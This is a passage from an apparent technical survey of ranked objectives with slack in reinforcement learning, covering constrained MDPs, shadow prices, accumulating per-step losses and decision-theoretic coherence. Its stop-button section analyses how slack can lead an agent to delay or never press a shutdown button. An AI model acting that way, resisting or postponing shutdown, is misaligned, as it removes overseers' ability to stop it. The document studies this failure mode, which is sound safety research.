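A designer can also use slack to decide how much performance to give up for reliability. In *Observational Robustness and Invariances in Reinforcement Learning via Lexicographic Objectives*, Jarne Ornia, Romao and colleagues (2022) use accurate observations to train agents that will later have to act on noisy ones. The first objective is expected reward, and the second is robustness, which means losing as little reward as possible when observations are noisy.

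Robustness would be a poor top objective. An agent that always takes the same action is perfectly robust, because noise cannot change its behaviour, but it is usually useless. When Jarne Ornia and colleagues included the robustness objective from the start of training, many agents learned a constant policy that did not solve the task. The researchers therefore introduced the objective only after a third of the training.

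Their method uses whole-policy slack. It searches for the most robust policy whose total reward is within ε of the best, and they describe ε as a direct control over the trade-off. They tested it in three small simulated worlds where the agent had to avoid lava or moving obstacles. The table gives the median reward over ten training runs, with and without noise during testing.

| World | Ordinary training, no noise | Ordinary training, noise | Robust training, no noise | Robust training, noise |
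|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gap in lava | 0.95 | 0.80 | 0.95 | 0.95 |
| Lava crossing | 0.95 | 0.50 | 0.93 | 0.92 |
| Moving obstacles | 0.91 | 0.23 | 0.91 | 0.77 |

In the lava crossing, the agent gave up 0.02 of reward in clean conditions and gained 0.42 in noisy ones. These agents had trained against the same kind of noise used in the test. Agents trained against another kind did slightly worse in the first two worlds and scored 0.61 in the third, still far above 0.23.

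These results support the idea that a small sacrifice on the top objective can bring a large benefit. They do not show the effect of changing the tolerance, because every run used the same one, apparently meant to preserve about 99% of the best reward.

### What the budget view concedes

Defenders of the budget view accept that slack brings trade-offs back into the ranking. They claim only that the loss is limited, with the expected total on each objective staying within δ of the best value that the budgets for higher-priority objectives allow.

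The limit is useful only if the designer can choose a sensible δ. Miura and colleagues acknowledge implicitly assuming that, for some problems, people find it easier to specify an acceptable deviation from the best cost than a fixed limit on the cost. This is plausible for travel time, since a driver may not mind a 10-second delay whatever it achieves. It is less plausible for collision risk, since few people would accept any increase without asking what they would get in return.

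## The view that slack turns a ranking into a priced trade-off

On the third view, a ranking with slack is an ordinary trade-off, except that nobody chose the exchange rate. The rate depends on the options the environment offers, and the designer might reject it if they saw it.

No group of researchers defends this view as a whole. It draws on results about constrained MDPs that researchers proved mostly to justify their training methods, and some researchers would dispute the conclusion. Skalse and colleagues call ranking two rewards qualitatively different from maximising one under a limit on the other. That is true of a strict ranking, but whole-policy slack turns the problem into a series of constrained MDPs, as the previous section described, so the results about constrained MDPs apply.

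### What a unit of slack gains

Let v(δ) be the best value of the lower objective that any policy reaches while staying within δ of the best on the top objective:

v(δ) = max J₂(π) over all policies π with J₁(π) ≥ J₁* − δ,

where J₁* is the highest attainable value of the top objective. More slack can never lower v, because every policy that meets a tight limit also meets a looser one.

Alcaraz gives an example with three actions, whose scores for avoiding violations and for reward are (0, 10), (−0.2, 15) and (−1, 20). If the agent must commit to one action, it takes the first until the slack reaches 0.2, then the second until the slack reaches 1, and then the third. An agent that may choose at random gets more reward when the slack is between 0 and 0.2 or between 0.2 and 1. With a slack of 0.1, for example, it can take either of the first two actions with equal probability, which gives an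 expected loss on violations of 0.1 and raises its expected reward from 10 to 12.5.

| Slack | Best reward with one fixed action | Best reward with random choice | Gain per unit of further slack |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10 | 10 | 25 |
| 0.1 | 10 | 12.5 | 25 |
| 0.2 | 15 | 15 | 6.25 |
| 0.5 | 15 | 16.9 | 6.25 |
| 1 | 20 | 20 | 0 |

The last column is the slope of v under random choice, which is the shadow price of the slack. In an example from Queen Mary University of London lecture notes, the shadow price of a scarce raw material is the most a firm would pay for one more unit of it.

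Letting the agent choose at random also changes an earlier result. With options A, B and C, the first unit of slack gained 5 units of output and the second gained 15, but only because the agent had to pick a single option. A coin toss between A and C has an expected score of (9, 10), so it uses the same slack as B, 1 unit, and produces twice the output on average. If the agent may toss coins, each unit of slack gains 10 units of expected output.

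### Why the price never rises

In both examples, further slack gains the same as before or less. This holds in general for two objectives. Suppose one policy is best for slack δ₁ and another for slack δ₂. The agent tosses a fair coin before it starts and follows one of them throughout. Its expected loss on the top objective is at most the average of δ₁ and δ₂, and its expected value on the lower objective is the average of v(δ₁) and v(δ₂). The best policy for the average slack does at least this well, so

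v((δ₁ + δ₂)/2) ≥ (v(δ₁) + v(δ₂))/2.

A biased coin gives the same result for every point between δ₁ and δ₂, so v is concave, meaning its graph never dips below the line segment joining any two of its points. As slack increases, the slope of v can only stay constant or fall, and v cannot jump at any positive slack.

This agent has to remember how its coin landed. *Constrained Reinforcement Learning Has Zero Duality Gap* (Paternain, Chamon and colleagues, 2019) shows that an agent can achieve the same values without this memory. The paper describes each policy by how often it takes each action in each state, with later steps counting for less. Averaging these frequencies for two policies always gives the frequencies of some third policy, which randomises as it acts. Since J₁ and J₂ are both weighted totals of the frequencies, the third policy's values are exactly the averages of the first two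 policies' values.

In a finite MDP, finding v(δ) is then a linear program, which optimises one weighted sum subject to limits on others. According to *Sensitivity Analysis* in the documentation for the optimisation software MOSEK, the best value of a linear program plotted against one limit forms connected straight segments, as in Alcaraz's example.

Randomised policies are not always necessary. *Deterministic Policy Gradient Primal-Dual Methods for Continuous-Space Constrained MDPs* (2024) proves the same concavity for agents that never randomise, provided the MDP is non-atomic, which roughly means that the agent has zero probability of landing in any one exact state. Such an agent can still mix the riskier and safer actions by taking one in some states and the other in the rest, because the state it lands in is random.

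The slope has a second meaning. Paternain and colleagues prove that the problem with a limit has the same best value as a problem without one, in which the agent maximises

J₂(π) + λ (J₁(π) − J₁* + δ)

for a suitable weight λ. That weight is the shadow price. The proof requires bounded rewards and some policy that does strictly better than the limit. Any positive slack guarantees such a policy, because the best policy for the top objective beats the limit by δ. Altman (1998), in *Constrained Markov decision processes with total cost criteria*, had obtained a similar result for countable state spaces. In Alcaraz's example, a weighted sum picks the middle action for any λ between 6.25 and 25. At exactly 6.25, the middle and last actions tie, and the best policy for a slack of 0.5 is a mixture of the two.

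Paternain and colleagues point out that slack and weights therefore lead to the same set of best compromises. They add that the relation between a limit and its weight is far from simple, and that limits are often much easier to specify than weights. A defender of the budget view could accept this and still prefer to set δ rather than a weight.

### An agent that ignores the stakes

The two methods can give different results when the problem changes and the designer's number stays the same. Miura and colleagues give an example with two paths to a goal, where the agent tries to minimise two costs. The first path has a higher-priority cost of 0 and a lower-priority cost of 1, and the second path has the reverse. With a slack of 0.3, the best policy takes the second path with probability 0.3, which reduces the expected lower-priority cost to 0.7. An agent that cannot randomise has to take the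 first path, where the lower-priority cost is 1.

Now suppose the first path's lower cost is 1,000 or 0.001. The table compares the slack agent with one that minimises a weighted sum in which one unit of top cost counts as much as 10 units of lower cost.

| Lower cost of the first path | Slack agent: chance of second path | Slack agent: expected lower cost | Saving per unit of slack | Weighted-sum agent: chance of second path |
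|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.001 | 0.3 | 0.0007 | 0.001 | 0 |
| 1 | 0.3 | 0.7 | 1 | 0 |
| 1,000 | 0.3 | 700 | 1,000 | 1 |

The slack agent uses its full slack of 0.3 in every row. If the top cost is the number of collisions, it accepts an expected 0.3 collisions to save as little as 0.0003 units of the lower cost. The shadow price changes by a factor of a million between the first row and the last without changing what the agent does. The weighted-sum agent refuses the trade when the saving is small, but when the saving reaches 1,000 it always takes the second path, which raises the top cost by more than three times what the slack would allow.

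Choosing between slack and a weight is like choosing between a cap and a tax on pollution. A cap fixes the quantity of pollution and lets its price vary, while a tax does the reverse. Slack works like a cap because it limits how much of the top objective the agent can give up. It therefore protects that objective better than a weight does when a lower objective offers a large gain. Its weakness is that the agent will use the whole allowance even for a tiny gain on a lower objective.

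Ignoring the size of the numbers is sometimes correct. If the lower-priority cost rises from 1 to 1,000 only because the designer has switched from kilograms to grams, the slack agent behaves as before, while the weighted-sum agent changes its behaviour for no reason. The objection to slack applies when the actual stakes change.

### Jumps and smooth curves

Miura and colleagues computed how the values of the objectives change as the slack grows, comparing the best randomised policies with lexicographic value iteration, which never randomises. In a search-and-rescue problem where rescue time ranks above fuel, the values for lexicographic value iteration jumped at certain levels of slack, while the randomised policies balanced time and fuel more finely. The values for lexicographic value iteration also fluctuated more in two of three car-racing tests.

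The jumps make slack hard to tune, because a small increase may do nothing or may suddenly admit a very different policy. One remedy is to let the agent randomise, which also makes planning easier. A linear program finds the best randomised policy in polynomial time, whereas finding the best deterministic one is NP-hard, so no known method does it quickly in every case. Miura and colleagues still see a use for deterministic policies when people need to interpret them. If the agent randomises, its loss on a single run can also exceed the slack. In the two-path example, it loses a full unit 30% of the time.

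With three objectives, even the best randomised policies can have uneven curves. More slack on the first objective lets the agent do better on the second, which tightens the limit on the second that applies when the agent optimises the third. The driver from the previous section, with 10 seconds of slack on both travel time and manual driving, used 0.8 litres of fuel on the ring road. Raising the slack on travel time to 40 seconds makes the highway admissible. The highway needs no manual driving, so the limit on manual driving drops from 130 seconds to 10 and excludes every other route. The driver now uses 1.2 litres, or about 1.17 on average if the planner may mix routes at random. The extra slack makes the third objective worse, so its price is negative, which the concavity of v for two objectives does not rule out.

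### The weights inside the training method

The link between slack and weighted sums is also visible in how some agents learn. Besides their version of Q-learning, Skalse and colleagues present a policy-gradient method, which adjusts the policy's parameters directly. For two objectives, each step follows the gradient of

(β₁ + λβ₂) J₁ + β₂ J₂,

where β₁ and β₂ are the learning rates for the two objectives. After each step, the method also adjusts λ:

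λ ← max{0, λ + ρ (J₁* − δ − J₁)},

where ρ is a small step size and J₁* is the value the agent has already reached on the top objective. If the policy has lost more than δ, λ rises and the top objective gets more weight. If the policy has slack left, λ falls. At any moment, the agent is therefore improving a weighted sum, and only the weights change. The textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes this scheme as often the most practical way to train an agent under constraints.

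In the two-path example, the agent repeatedly chooses the best path for the current λ and then updates λ. When λ is below the lower-priority cost at stake, the agent takes the second path, exceeds its slack by 0.7 and raises λ by 0.7ρ. When λ is above that cost, the agent takes the first path, leaves 0.3 of its slack unused and lowers λ by 0.3ρ. These changes cancel out only if the agent takes the second path 30% of the time. If the cost at stake is 1,000, λ climbs until it hovers around 1,000. If the cost is 0.001, λ hovers around 0.001, provided the steps are small enough. Because λ adjusts to offset the change in stakes, the agent ends up taking the second path 30% of the time in both cases.

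No single value of λ would produce this behaviour reliably. Calvo-Fullana, Paternain and colleagues (2021) prove this in *State Augmented Constrained Reinforcement Learning* with an agent that must spend at least a third of its time in each of two regions and as much of the rest as possible in a corridor between them. If time in either region counts for less than time in the corridor, the agent returns to the corridor whenever it can and neglects at least one region. If one region counts for more than both the corridor and the other region, the agent stays in that region permanently. If all three count the same, every policy has the same score, so the agent has no reason to choose the right one.

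Calvo-Fullana and colleagues therefore let the agent keep adjusting its weights while it works. Each region's weight grows with the time the agent still has to spend there, and when that shortfall is large enough, the agent moves to the region. In their test, the agent met the requirement on average over time, although no individual policy did. A designer using slack who stops training at an arbitrary moment may therefore leave the agent with the wrong weight. In the two-path example, the agent leaves the slack unused if λ is slightly too high and loses a full unit if it is slightly too low.

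Skalse and colleagues, who do not aim for a lasting trade-off, let the tolerance shrink to zero during training and make β₂ shrink faster than β₁. The top objective's weight relative to the lower one, λ + β₁/β₂, therefore grows without limit. In effect, their agent approaches a strict ranking through a series of weighted sums that increasingly favor the top objective.

Jarne Ornia and colleagues use the same update but deliberately keep a positive tolerance to trade reward for robustness. They criticise earlier work for adding robustness terms to the objective, arguing that the resulting policies lack guarantees and are hard to explain. Their own agent also follows a weighted sum at every step, but the designer specifies the acceptable loss and the algorithm searches for the weight. This helps designers who can judge the loss more easily than the weight.

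### A large enough weight

A defender of ranked objectives can reply that if the existence of a matching weight turned a ranking into a trade-off, strict rankings would be trade-offs too, because a weighted sum can also reproduce a strict ranking in any one finite MDP. In Alcaraz's example, the first 0.2 of slack gains 25 units of reward per unit of slack, so an agent that gives avoiding violations a weight above 25 always chooses the first action, as it would under a strict ranking. A finite MDP has finitely many deterministic policies, so the initial slope of v is finite, and any weight above that slope reproduces the strict ranking.

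The reply is correct about any single finite problem, so the difference must lie across problems. Freire and Delgado (2017), in *GUBS*, study agents that rank the probability of reaching a goal above cost. They prove that for any two policies in one problem, a large enough penalty for giving up makes the agent prefer the one more likely to reach the goal. They also prove that for any fixed penalty, there is another problem in which the agent prefers the policy less likely to reach the goal. Suppose one policy succeeds with probability 0.90 at an expected cost of 1,000 and another with probability 0.89 at a cost of 1. If failure adds a penalty to the cost, the penalty must exceed 99,900 for the agent to prefer the first policy. If the gap in probability were 0.001 instead of 0.01, the penalty would have to exceed 999,000.

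Across all these problems, a strict ranking gives the same choice, a fixed weight sets the same rate of exchange between objectives, and a fixed slack sets the same maximum loss on the higher-priority objective. This view is therefore right that slack allows trade-offs that a strict ranking rules out. But slack is not equivalent to a weighted sum, because no fixed weight behaves like a fixed slack when the stakes vary.

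With continuous actions, there can be a single problem in which no weighted sum picks the same action as a strict ranking. Suppose a car chooses its distance x from the centre of the lane, the top objective is −x² and the lower objective is x. A strict ranking sets x = 0. With weight λ on the top objective, the car maximises x − λx² and sets x = 1/(2λ), which is never zero. Here v(δ) = √δ for small slacks, so the gain in the lower objective per unit of slack grows without limit as the slack shrinks to zero. Shakerinava and colleagues mention a general form of this problem, in which no way of assigning one number to each point of a square can represent the strict order over all its points.

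Some theoretical work assumes away the difference between rankings and weights. In the model of Xue and colleagues, a lower objective can gain at most λ for each unit lost on a higher one. With two objectives, any weight above λ on the higher one therefore picks the same policy as the strict ranking in every problem the model covers. *Beyond the Lower Bound* (2025) also uses a trade-off parameter, in a setting where agents choose repeatedly among the same options.

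Ranking may still help such an agent learn. *Efficient Online Lexicographic Generalized Low-Rank Matrix Bandits* (2026) compares a learner that filters options in order of priority with one that combines the objectives into a single score. The filtering learner's guarantee for the top objective does not depend on the trade-off parameter, while the single-score learner's guarantee weakens as the parameter grows.

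### Stating the exchange rate openly

If some price is unavoidable once trade-offs are allowed, a designer might prefer to choose it. Freire and Delgado, who also find a strict ranking too rigid, propose this for tasks with a goal. Their agent maximises the expected value of

u(C) + K if it reaches the goal, and u(C) if it does not,

where C is the total cost of the run, u is a utility that falls as the cost rises, and K is the value of reaching the goal. The utility u must stay between a fixed minimum and maximum. If K is larger than the difference between these, any run that reaches the goal is better than any run that fails, whatever the costs.

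This ordering applies to finished runs. When the agent chooses between policies, it may still accept a lower chance of success, but only up to a point. If u ranges from 0 to 1, a policy with success probability P′ can beat one with a higher probability P only if

P′/P > K/(1 + K).

With K = 9, a policy that is certain to succeed can lose only to one that succeeds more than 90% of the time. With K above 89, the policy with a success probability of 0.90 beats the one with 0.89, whatever their costs. The designer can set this limit without knowing the costs in advance, much as with slack. Unlike slack, K also determines how much success is worth within the limit. At K = 9, each percentage point of success is worth 0.09 units of expected utility.

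Freire and Delgado illustrate the difference with a person who must cross a river above a waterfall. In their experiments, the person can walk to a bridge and cross safely in 201 steps, or swim and risk being carried over the edge. A strict ranking always chooses the bridge. With their utility function, u(C) = e^(−0.1C), a 201-step run has almost zero utility. Suppose a swim takes 30 steps and succeeds 99% of the time. The agent then swims if K is below about 4.9 and otherwise walks to the bridge. An agent with a slack of 0.01 on the probability of success would also swim, but it would do so even if the swim took 200 steps, only one fewer than the bridge.

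The open exchange rate makes planning harder, because the best action now depends on the accumulated cost as well as the position, and the planner has to track both. Someone who has walked 100 steps has almost no utility from low cost left to lose, so they have little reason to risk a swim that they might have chosen at the start. The designer also has to choose K and u, which are the kind of numbers that designers use rankings to avoid.

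A designer who prefers to set slack can at least check the resulting trade-off after planning. In a finite MDP, the designer can calculate the shadow price from the solution to the linear program. In the two-path example where the cost in the lower objective is 0.001, the designer would see that the policy was giving up the top objective at a rate of one full unit for each thousandth of a unit of the lower one, and could set the slack to zero.

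## Whether small losses add up over many decisions

Most working algorithms apply slack afresh at every decision, and an agent may make thousands of decisions. If the slack per decision is η and the discount factor is γ, the total loss on the higher objective can reach η/(1 − γ), which is 100η when γ = 0.99. The total may therefore exceed the limit that the designer chose, which the budget view relies on to justify slack.

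### How the losses accumulate

Let V*(s) be the highest value on the top objective that any policy can attain from state s. Let Q*(s, a) be the value of taking action a in s and then acting optimally for that objective. The filter keeps an action only if Q*(s, a) ≥ V*(s) − η.

Now take a policy that is best for the top objective and replace its first action with another that passes the filter. The policy's value falls by at most η. Replacing the second action as well costs at most another η, but this loss comes one step later, so it counts as γη. The third replacement costs at most γ²η. An agent that uses its slack at every step can therefore lose at most

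η + γη + γ²η + … = η/(1 − γ).

Skalse and colleagues prove the bound this way, using a series of policies that switch from one rule to the other after n steps. They also show that no smaller bound holds in general. Their example has a single state and two actions. One action gives a reward of η on the top objective each time it is chosen, and the other gives nothing. Choosing the worse action once reduces the return by exactly η, because the agent stays in the same state. The action therefore passes the filter. An agent that always chooses it gets a return of 0, whereas the best policy gets η/(1 − γ).

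The factor 1/(1 − γ) is roughly the number of steps over which rewards still matter, so the same slack permits a much larger loss when the agent looks further ahead.

| Discount factor γ | Largest total loss with η = 0.01 | η that caps the total loss at 0.5 |
|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 0.1 | 0.05 |
| 0.99 | 1 | 0.005 |
| 0.999 | 10 | 0.0005 |

### The stop button

Suppose a machine is running and the agent has two actions. Pressing the stop button gives a reward of 1 on the top objective and ends the task. Waiting gives 0 on the top objective and 0.001 on the lower one, and leaves the machine running. With γ = 0.99, pressing after n steps of waiting is worth 0.99ⁿ on the top objective. The discount could represent a 1% chance at each step that the button breaks.

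The top Q-value of pressing is 1, and that of waiting is 0.99 × 1 = 0.99, calculated on the assumption that the agent will press at the next step. Under a strict ranking, the agent therefore presses at once.

With a slack of 0.01, the cut-off is 0.99 and waiting passes the filter. On the lower objective, waiting forever is worth 0.001/(1 − 0.99) = 0.1 and pressing is worth 0, so the agent waits. The state and Q-values are the same at every later step, so it never presses the button. Its value on the top objective is therefore 0, and the loss of 1 equals the bound.

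The learned values do not show this loss. Under lexicographic Q-learning, the top objective's table still holds 1 for pressing and 0.99 for waiting, because its updates always use the maximum over all actions. A designer who takes the highest entry as a forecast would expect a value of 1 and get 0. To detect the loss, the designer has to evaluate the policy the agent actually follows, for example by averaging the rewards from test runs.

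Skalse and colleagues also allow the SARSA update rule, which uses the value of the action the agent takes next instead of the maximum. With SARSA, the estimate for waiting falls during training for as long as the agent keeps waiting, and the agent presses once the estimate drops below the cut-off. But SARSA does not help in their one-state example, because the two actions there differ in value by exactly η whatever the agent does later. The worse action therefore always passes the filter.

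Without discounting (γ = 1), even a strict ranking would fail. Pressing later would be worth as much as pressing now, so waiting and pressing would tie at every step, and the lower objective would always break the tie in favour of waiting. The conditions of Theorem 1 exclude this case.

### Capping the total

The rule of Wray and colleagues, η = (1 − γ)δ, sets the per-step slack η so that this bound on the total loss equals δ. Their proof compares the value that the planner calculates for an objective with the value that the final policy delivers. Each step adds a shortfall of at most η, so the discounted shortfalls sum to at most η/(1 − γ), which is δ. The guarantee holds from every state. For lower objectives, it limits the loss relative to the best value attainable with the actions that the filters for higher objectives have kept.

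To cap the loss at 0.5 in the stop-button example, the designer sets η = 0.01 × 0.5 = 0.005. The cut-off rises to 0.995, so waiting fails the filter and the agent presses the button at once. This keeps all of the top objective's value but gains nothing on the lower objective, even though the designer was willing to give up half of the top objective's value.

Increasing δ makes no difference until it reaches 1, where η is 0.01 and the agent never presses. Changing the discount factor does not produce intermediate behavior either. Waiting one step lowers the value by 1 − γ, and the rule permits a loss of (1 − γ)δ per step, so waiting is allowed only if δ is at least 1.

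### Spending half the budget

Whole-policy slack of 0.5 allows a middle course, because the agent may follow any plan with a top value of at least 0.5. It could count its steps, wait 68 times and then press, which gives a top value of about 0.505. A 69th wait would bring the value just below 0.5.

It could also press at random, with the same probability p at every step. Its top value is then

p/(1 − 0.99(1 − p)),

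which equals 0.5 when p is 1/101, or about 0.0099. The agent waits 100 steps on average, and in about 14% of runs the machine is still running after 200.

A third plan is to toss a fair coin at the start, press at once on heads and never press on tails. This plan scores 0.5 on the top objective and 0.05 on the lower one, the same as pressing at random. Under whole-policy slack, a 50% chance of never stopping therefore counts as no worse than a delay that almost certainly ends. This matters if people rely on the button to keep control of the machine.

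### Replanning with fresh slack

Planners often recalculate as they go, to correct for errors or use new information. Suppose the agent has planned to wait 68 times and recalculates after the first wait. The machine is still running, and the best attainable value from that point is again 1. A fresh slack of 0.5 again permits 68 waits. If the agent recalculates at every step, it carries out only the first wait of each plan and never presses. Its actual behaviour therefore loses 1, even though each plan would lose less than 0.5 if the agent followed it to the end.

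Replanning does not affect pressing at random, because each calculation gives the same probability of 0.0099. Replanning the coin toss makes the agent toss again at every step, so it stops after one wait on average and loses only about 0.01. The same slack can therefore reduce the top objective by 1, 0.5 or 0.01, depending on which of three almost equally good plans the planner happens to find.

| Rule | Behaviour | Top value | Lower value |
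|---|---|---|---|
| Strict ranking | Presses at once | 1 | 0 |
| Per-decision slack of 0.01 | Never presses | 0 | 0.1 |
| Per-decision slack of 0.005 | Presses at once | 1 | 0 |
| Whole-policy slack of 0.5, counting steps | Waits 68 steps, then presses | 0.505 | 0.0495 |
| Whole-policy slack of 0.5, pressing at random | Presses with probability 0.0099 at each step | 0.5 | 0.05 |
| Whole-policy slack of 0.5, counting steps but replanning at each one | Never presses | 0 | 0.1 |

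To keep its total loss within the limit, an agent that replans has to remember how much slack it has spent. After each action, its remaining slack is

δ′ = (δ − loss)/γ,

where the loss is V*(s) − Q*(s, a) for the action it took. The division by γ converts the remainder into the units of the next step, at which rewards count for less. Waiting once reduces the slack from 0.5 to (0.5 − 0.01)/0.99, or about 0.495. After 68 waits the agent has 0.0097 left, which is less than the 0.01 that another wait would cost, so it presses.

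*Budgeted Reinforcement Learning in Continuous State Space* (Carrara, Laroche and colleagues, 2019) makes the remaining budget part of the state. At each step, the agent chooses both an action and a budget for the next step. The budget limits a cost instead of a shortfall from the best value, but the stop button fits this model if each wait has a cost of 0.01.

For every state and budget, the agent considers probability distributions over actions and next budgets. Among those whose expected cost is within the current budget, it picks the one with the highest expected reward, breaking ties by lowest expected cost. Carrara and colleagues prove that, with correct Q-values, this rule is optimal for all states and budgets at once. An agent that recalculates from its current state and remaining budget therefore gains nothing by changing its plan. A designer can also change the budget after training,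 which an ordinary constrained MDP does not allow.

However, learning the Q-values becomes harder. In ordinary value iteration, each round of updates brings any two sets of estimates closer together, which guarantees convergence. Carrara and colleagues show that their updates can instead push two sets of estimates apart by any factor. They found that the estimates converged in experiments on a simulated dialogue system and a simulated driving task, but have no proof that this will happen in general.

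### Whether past risks should count

It seems fair to charge the agent for its own waiting. The case for memory is weaker when chance, not the agent, has used up the allowance. Chong, Miller and Adaska (2011), in *On Bellman's principle with inequality constraints*, examine an example that Haviv published in 1996. A process has an even chance of entering a dead end, which pays nothing and spends 20% of its time in bad states, or of reaching a state y where the agent must choose:

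- Action a leads to $10 per step.
- Action b leads to $20 per step, with 10% of the time in bad states.

The expected share of time in bad states must not exceed 12.5%. Calculated from the start, b gives an average of 20% and 10%, or 15%, so the agent must plan to take a. But an agent that replans at y and applies the same limit afresh switches to b, because b's 10% is acceptable there and b earns more reward. The process as a whole then exceeds the limit.

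Chong and colleagues resolve this by tightening the limit at y to 5%, because the risk of the dead end has already used up part of the allowance. They prove that, under fairly general conditions, the original plan remains optimal at later states if the limit changes this way.

They doubt that Haviv would be satisfied. Once the agent has reached y, it has avoided the dead end, so it is odd for that danger to still restrict its choice. They call this a legitimate concern and conclude that a constraint should cover only what the decision-maker can control.

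Slack is partly consistent with this advice, because it measures loss from the best attainable value and so doesn't count unavoidable dead ends against the agent. But it can create the opposite conflict. Suppose that under action a the agent spends 5% of its time in bad states, and the slack is 3 percentage points. At y, b is 5 points worse than a, which exceeds the slack. Measured from the start, b is only 2.5 points worse, because the agent reaches y half the time. The agent therefore plans to take b, but would reject it if it applied the full slack again at y.

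### What strict rankings keep

A strict ranking avoids these conflicts. Shakerinava and colleagues prove that a finite MDP with strictly ranked objectives and discounting always has a deterministic policy that needs no memory and is optimal from every starting state. The agent only has to choose the action with the lexicographically best Q-values in each state. In the stop-button example, the agent presses the button whenever the machine is running, regardless of how it reached that state.

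In a constrained MDP or a ranking with whole-policy slack, the best policy may have to randomise, as in the two-path example, and the best policy without memory may depend on where the agent starts.

Shakerinava and colleagues trace the difference to the axioms of rational choice. A strict ranking violates only the continuity axiom, while a constrained MDP also violates independence. Under independence, mixing two options with the same third option, in the same proportions, should not change which of the two is better. Haviv's example violates this because b is better than a when the agent starts at y, but a is better when each comes with the same 50% chance of the dead end.

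Whole-policy slack also violates their theory of sequential choice's assumption that past events do not affect preferences about the future. An agent that counts its steps prefers to keep waiting when the machine has just started but prefers to press after 68 waits, although its options are the same both times.

Per-decision slack needs neither memory nor randomness, and replanning does not change its choices, because the filter depends only on the current state. This is an advantage over whole-policy slack, but the designer has to make the slack very small to keep the total loss within a chosen limit.

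### Why safe slack is usually too tight

Tercan and Prabhu object that such small slacks generally leave too little room for what users want. They report that Pineda, Wray and Zilberstein noticed the same problem. Wray and colleagues themselves say that designers can relax their rule in practice.

The rule is strict because it assumes that the agent loses the full η at every step. If a suboptimal action passes the filter only once every ten steps, the total loss with γ = 0.99 is at most about 10.5η instead of 100η, and a budget of 0.5 would allow a slack of about 0.048 instead of 0.005. But the designer seldom knows in advance how often such actions will pass.

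In tasks without discounting, the rule permits no slack, since 1 − γ is zero. If the task lasts at most T steps, the designer can use η = δ/T instead. A driver allowed to lose a total of 10 seconds over 200 intersections could then lose only 0.05 seconds at each one, which would rule out almost any detour.

In experiments without discounting, Miura and colleagues gave the per-decision filter as much slack at each step as the whole-policy method had for the entire task, instead of using a worst-case rule. This could have led to very large losses, but on one of three simulated racetracks the filter gave up no time to improve the lower objectives. Losses that could add up do not always do so, because the agent also needs repeated opportunities to trade the top objective for a lower one.

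Estimation error makes the problem worse for agents that learn, because η must also be at least twice the largest error in the Q-values. With γ = 0.999 and a budget of 0.5, η is 0.0005, so no error can exceed 0.00025. If single observations have a standard deviation of 1, reducing the standard error of an average to that level takes 16 million observations.

Planning with approximate values raises a similar difficulty. In Wray and Zilberstein's driving example, the car's planner has only a probability that the driver is tired. If rewards vary by 1 per step, γ = 0.99 and the budget is 0.5, their formula leaves some slack only if the sampled probabilities of tiredness are less than 0.00005 apart. Covering the range from 0 to 1 would take about 20,000 samples for each position of the car.

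A designer who can test the finished policy can instead start with a larger η, measure the actual loss on the top objective, and reduce η if the loss exceeds the budget. This works when the loss rises gradually with η, but in the stop-button example the loss jumps at η = 0.01, because the agent presses the button at once if η is below 0.01 and never presses it otherwise.

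## Whether a ranking with slack is a coherent preference

Decision theorists call preferences coherent when they satisfy certain axioms of consistent choice. A strict ranking of objectives satisfies all the standard axioms except continuity. Slack permits trade-offs that a strict ranking forbids, but it only partly restores continuity. It also breaks transitivity, independence or both, depending on how the designer applies it.

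### Hausner's theorem

By Hausner's theorem, an agent whose preferences satisfy every standard axiom except continuity compares lists of expected utilities in lexicographic order. The other axioms are independence, completeness and transitivity. Completeness means that the agent either prefers one of any two lotteries or is indifferent between them. Transitivity means that if p is at least as good as q, and q is at least as good as r, then p is at least as good as r.

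In the form that Shakerinava and colleagues use, the theorem also holds in reverse, so any agent that ranks lotteries by such lists satisfies all three axioms. Nakamura notes that Hausner's own axioms allow an infinitely long list, but designers use only finite ones.

Different lists of objectives can represent the same preferences. The designer can add any multiple of a higher objective to a lower one, for example by replacing output with output plus five times safety. The agent compares two options on output only when they tie on safety, so the extra term is the same for both. Adding even a little output to safety would change the preferences.

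Shakerinava and colleagues extend the theorem to MDPs by treating a run as a sequence of events. They add one axiom, memorylessness, under which a past event either leaves preferences about the future unchanged or ends the task. The value of a run is then

u(e·τ) = r(e) + Γ(e) u(τ),

where e is the first event, τ is the rest of the run and r(e) is a list of rewards. The matrix Γ(e) replaces the discount factor. It lets later safety count towards the value of output but never lets later output count towards safety. To get the usual single γ, they need a stronger axiom, under which delaying any sequence by one event shrinks its importance by the same factor.

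Preferences do not need to be complete to have a representation built from lexicographic lists. McCarthy, Mikkola and Thomas (2017) obtain one in *Representation of strongly independent preorders by vector-valued functions* while letting the agent find some options incomparable. They keep transitivity and independence, the two axioms that slack puts at risk.

### How slack creates cycles

Suppose an agent compares options in pairs and chooses the safer one, unless their safety differs by 1 or less, in which case it decides by output. This rule is a lexicographic semiorder. Duncan Luce defined a semiorder in 1956 as a comparison in which x beats y only if x's score exceeds y's by more than a fixed amount. *Intransitivity of Preferences* (Tversky, 1969) applied the idea to several criteria considered in order. Its example is an employer who cares far more about intelligence than experience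 but knows that test scores are unreliable. The employer treats applicants within 3 IQ points of each other as equally bright and hires the more experienced one.

This sensible-looking rule can go in circles. Take three options scored on safety and output: a is (2, 0), b is (1.2, 1) and c is (0.4, 2). With a slack of 1:

- b beats a, because their safety differs by only 0.8 and b has more output.
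- c beats b, for the same reason.
- a beats c, because their safety differs by 1.6.

Lexicographic comparison of lists is always transitive, so no assignment of lists to a, b and c can reproduce these preferences. Hausner's theorem therefore does not apply to them.

The cycle arises because two differences small enough for the agent to ignore add up to one that is too large to ignore. *Intransitivity in Theory and in the Real World* (2015) describes the same effect for agents that cannot perceive small differences. With one criterion, such an agent may be indifferent between a and b and between b and c, yet prefer a to c. Additional criteria can break these ties in a way that creates a cycle.

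If the slack is smaller than every real difference in safety, the agent ignores none of those differences, and its preferences match the strict ranking. In the example, any slack below 0.8 removes the cycle. Slack that serves only as an error margin can therefore leave the ranking coherent, as long as nobody later adds options whose safety differs by less than the slack. A designer who wants the agent to give up real amounts of safety cannot use this defence.

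Shrinking small differences instead of ignoring them does not help in general. Tversky considered rules that apply an increasing function to the difference on each criterion and add up the results. He proved that with three or more criteria, such a rule is transitive only if every function is linear, which makes it a weighted sum. Suppose an agent cubes each difference, so that small ones count for very little. Then (2, 2, 0) beats (0, 3, 1), which beats (1, 1, 2), which beats (2, 2, 0), each time by 8 − 1 − 1 = 6.

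### The money pump

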